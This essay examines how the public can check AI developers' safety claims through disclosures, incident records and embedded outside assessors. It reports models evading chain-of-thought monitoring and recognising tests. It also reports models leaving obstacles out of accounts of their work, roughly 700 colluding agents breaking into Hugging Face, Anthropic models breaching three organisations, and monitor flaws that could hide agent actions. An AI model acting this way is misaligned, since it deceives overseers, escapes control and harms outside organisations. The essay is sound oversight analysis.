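In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI admitted that it is better than GPT-6 Astra "at evading chain of thought (CoT) monitoring in some tests". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which developers read for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

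OpenAI's admission goes against its own interests, because businesses don't want to pay for software that hides problems from them, and OpenAI would like regulators to believe that it can supervise its models. That makes it good evidence that monitoring has become less reliable, even though a determined sceptic could call it boasting, since evading a monitor takes skill. The admission may still understate the problem, because a developer with a much worse result could also have written "in some tests".

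OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Because OpenAI also published bad results, readers have some reason to think it is honest about the good ones. But if the model recognises more tests and evades more monitoring, the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before, even if OpenAI reported it honestly.

Exame, citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe some unreleased models as even harder to control. The companies confirmed specific safety measures but announced no general halt to releases. Anthropic added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk. For models that nobody outside has tested, the public has only statements from the developers and their staff.

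## What outsiders found when they checked AI developers

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, announced that somebody had attacked its systems. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI worked this out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If someone had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had broken into another company, it could have sincerely answered no.

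### How the public heard about the break-ins

The table gives the dates of two incidents from 2026 in which developers' models reached real systems without permission. The dates for Anthropic's models come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Systems reached | When | When the developer knew | Who told the public first | Delay |
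|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | 3 days for the attack, 8 days for who was behind it |
| Those of three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | Up to four months |

If a developer is slow to discover an incident, that casts doubt on its competence, while a delay in telling people about it casts doubt on its honesty. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done and disclosed it a day later. But the victim had already made the attack public, so the quick disclosure doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody had been looking for the culprit.

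Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, because the press coverage followed the company's announcement. But Anthropic made the disclosure nine days after OpenAI's admission, when journalists and officials had good reason to ask other developers about similar incidents. The delay of up to four months could mean that the company noticed late, or that it noticed early and waited.

OpenAI looks slower to disclose the problem if we count from an earlier date. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, says the problem began when models in training found a way to reach the internet without authorisation, two months before the July disclosure. The group adds that an OpenAI team noticed agents working on separate tasks communicating with one another. If the team noticed this before the attack, OpenAI had a warning it could have shared.

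More admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website, mentioned in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Google confirmed an incident in a test of its Gemini model only after a press report. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A claim in a lawsuit isn't proof, but if the number is even roughly right, the well-known incidents are a small share of the total.

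### What assessors found inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors have mostly tested models through an interface like the one customers use. This lets them learn a lot about what a model can do, but very little about whether the developer would notice if its own agents misbehaved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which assessors usually work in the developer's offices and have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work.

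METR carried out the first such assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have disclosed these in even a completely honest system card, because nobody had known about them.

The second check followed the attack on Hugging Face, when METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI gave the three investigators two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. In its August report, METR said that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly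 trying to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. According to Fortune, both reports found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. That agreement is some evidence that OpenAI's account is right, but the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI for their material. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. A gap in OpenAI's records could therefore have carried over into both reports. Goldman's warning about experts who follow one another applies less strongly here, since the investigators examined the material themselves and drew their own conclusions.

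They also had 70,000 messages to examine, and could probably have read very little of them in six days. They may have had no better option than to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which in their own words have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident. The investigators, who were studying agents that nobody had supervised properly, therefore relied on other agents whose work they could only partly check.

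Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word for them.

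OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the assessors had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed any findings or how serious those findings were. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future assessments.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

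On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded assessors. He thought these assessors were key to verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would give independent assessors "employee-like access" too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

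Charnock and colleagues have worked out in detail what such a commitment should involve. They recommend that assessors examine at least three things:

- whether the developer's monitors catch harmful behaviour by its internal agents, and whether staff act on the alarms;
- whether the agents can get round the restrictions on what they may do; and
- whether models behave as intended throughout their training and use.

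A developer should give assessors any further information they ask for, or tell them its specific reason for refusing. Assessors should work continuously, because models and safeguards change so quickly that a review could soon be out of date. For example, OpenAI was expanding its system during METR and Redwood's monitoring review, and their findings describe the system only as it stood on or before 21 July.

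Charnock and colleagues also want a named senior employee to be accountable for the developer's response. If that person leaves a serious problem unresolved, the problem should go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to government in the worst cases. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to follow and report on its progress.

### OpenAI's arrangement with four assessors

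In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, the company named four organisations that would work with it. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI.
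- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a further review of monitoring.
- Transluce is judging the quality of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is analysing them during training. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

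Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms unusually fully, and says plainly that they don't amount to employee-like access. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length. Compared with what Charnock and colleagues recommend, they look like this:

| | Recommendation | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
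| Requests for more access | Granted unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse | OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Redactions | Only sensitive information, never a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask Transluce and Apollo to redact confidential information. Both can say how this affected their conclusions |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Two from Apollo, one from Transluce |
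| Unresolved problems | To the board or another oversight body | Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Duration and access fall well short of the recommendations, but the terms for publication come closer. They are better than METR's terms in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Under the new terms, Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI refuses a request or removes evidence, which they need to know before they can draw any conclusion from silence.

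Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This makes some sense, because an engineer speaking casually may be wrong or may not know the whole story. But if an employee mentions a problem that left no trace in the records, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then reveal only that OpenAI had declined.

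### The case for and against OpenAI's limits

In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what assessors have overlooked.

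Assessors are most likely to miss something when they don't know what to ask for. METR and Redwood could look for holes in a monitoring system because they knew it existed. An assessor who doesn't know that a team once shelved a worrying test won't ask for its results, and an employee outside the approved list may be the only person who would mention it.

Employees may also be afraid to speak. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while collaborating with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Korbak has reason to judge OpenAI harshly after being fired, but Transluce, which has a strong interest in staying on good terms with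 the company, agrees that the access it received isn't employee-like.

Thezvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices, which Amodei wanted assessors to do. METR's assignment is also narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

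Mother Jones goes further and argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company can decide much of what the investigators see. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the argument doesn't depend on the magazine's motives. Control is a matter of degree, however, and an assessor who can't choose every document may still find something the company would have preferred to hide, as METR and Redwood did in the monitoring system.

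OpenAI answers that the industry hasn't yet agreed on standards for embedded assessments, and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it wants to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

These concerns are genuine. An assessor who knows how a developer trains its models would be valuable to a rival, and one who sees an unpatched weakness could reveal it by accident. Outside testing has also caused incidents. OpenAI describes one in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access. It describes another in a test by the security company Irregular, whose environment was supposed to be isolated but was connected to the internet.

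But most of these reasons support limiting what assessors carry away, rather than what they learn. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised visits, background checks, limits on what assessors can take off site, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. In the summer, METR's and Redwood's researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. With those precautions in place, it is hard to see what secret OpenAI protects by choosing which of its engineers they may interview. Legal risk might better explain why OpenAI chooses, since an assessor could hear something that later helps a plaintiff. A company facing lawsuits would naturally worry about that, but the public does not share this concern.

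A start-up investor writing in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to leave out of public reports. The assessors' conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement would still go on record. This would stop a developer from deciding for itself which embarrassing facts are too dangerous to publish, but both sides would have to accept the reviewer.

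### Whether assessors who need access deserve trust

A layperson can't inspect a training run, so she has to take the assessors' word as she previously took the developer's. The assessors still help her, because they don't profit directly from sales of the model and she can compare their claims with the developer's. The resident near the chemical plant had no such second expert.

But assessors need developers too. Of the six most recent evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR wrote five in partnership with the developer. The other covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one motive to please the company. However, OpenAI pays for the computing, approves individual staff members and will help decide whether Transluce returns in 2027.

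A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this dependence could matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer's monitoring has a serious flaw. Assessors with good access would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time, and they never report one that isn't there. If they publish everything they find, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 17 per cent. If half of their discoveries never reach the public, because the developer redacts them or the assessors tone them down to keep their access, a clean report lowers it only to about 38 per cent. The result would be the same if the assessors published everything but had such poor access that they found the flaw only 40 per cent of the time.

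Bad news from assessors is more convincing than good news, since they risk losing their access when they publish it. They also have some incentive to find problems, because an assessor that never finds any may struggle to attract donors or attention. But METR's and Redwood's findings don't look like false alarms, since OpenAI responded by fixing vulnerabilities.

A developer could also choose its assessors the way drug companies chose researchers in Holman and Bruner's history, by inviting back honest people whose methods happen to produce favourable results. OpenAI's behaviour so far doesn't fit that pattern very well. It signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after METR and Redwood published criticism of its monitoring. Thezvi, who is critical of the terms, thinks all four choices are good. Still, a developer can get some of the same benefit by picking capable critics and then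 narrowing what they study.

Assessors would depend less on invitations if the law guaranteed their access. Charnock and colleagues point to banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, where American law provides for on-site inspections. A bank doesn't choose its inspector, so the inspector can be strict without worrying about being replaced. For AI, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. But because the developer hires the auditor, an auditor could lose a client by being strict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

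In 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* that it invites outside experts partly to "foster trust" in its tests and safeguards. An assessment can build trust whether or not the safeguards work, especially if the public hears that respected outsiders visited but never reads what they were unable to see. To place trust well, as O'Neill wants, people have to pay attention to those limits. Readers of Transluce's report can learn what it asked for and didn't get, which they couldn't learn from a headline about independent assessors.

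Unreleased models remain the hardest for the public to judge. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish any results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. If Transluce finds something alarming in one of these models, the public will depend on that committee to act and may never learn about the finding.
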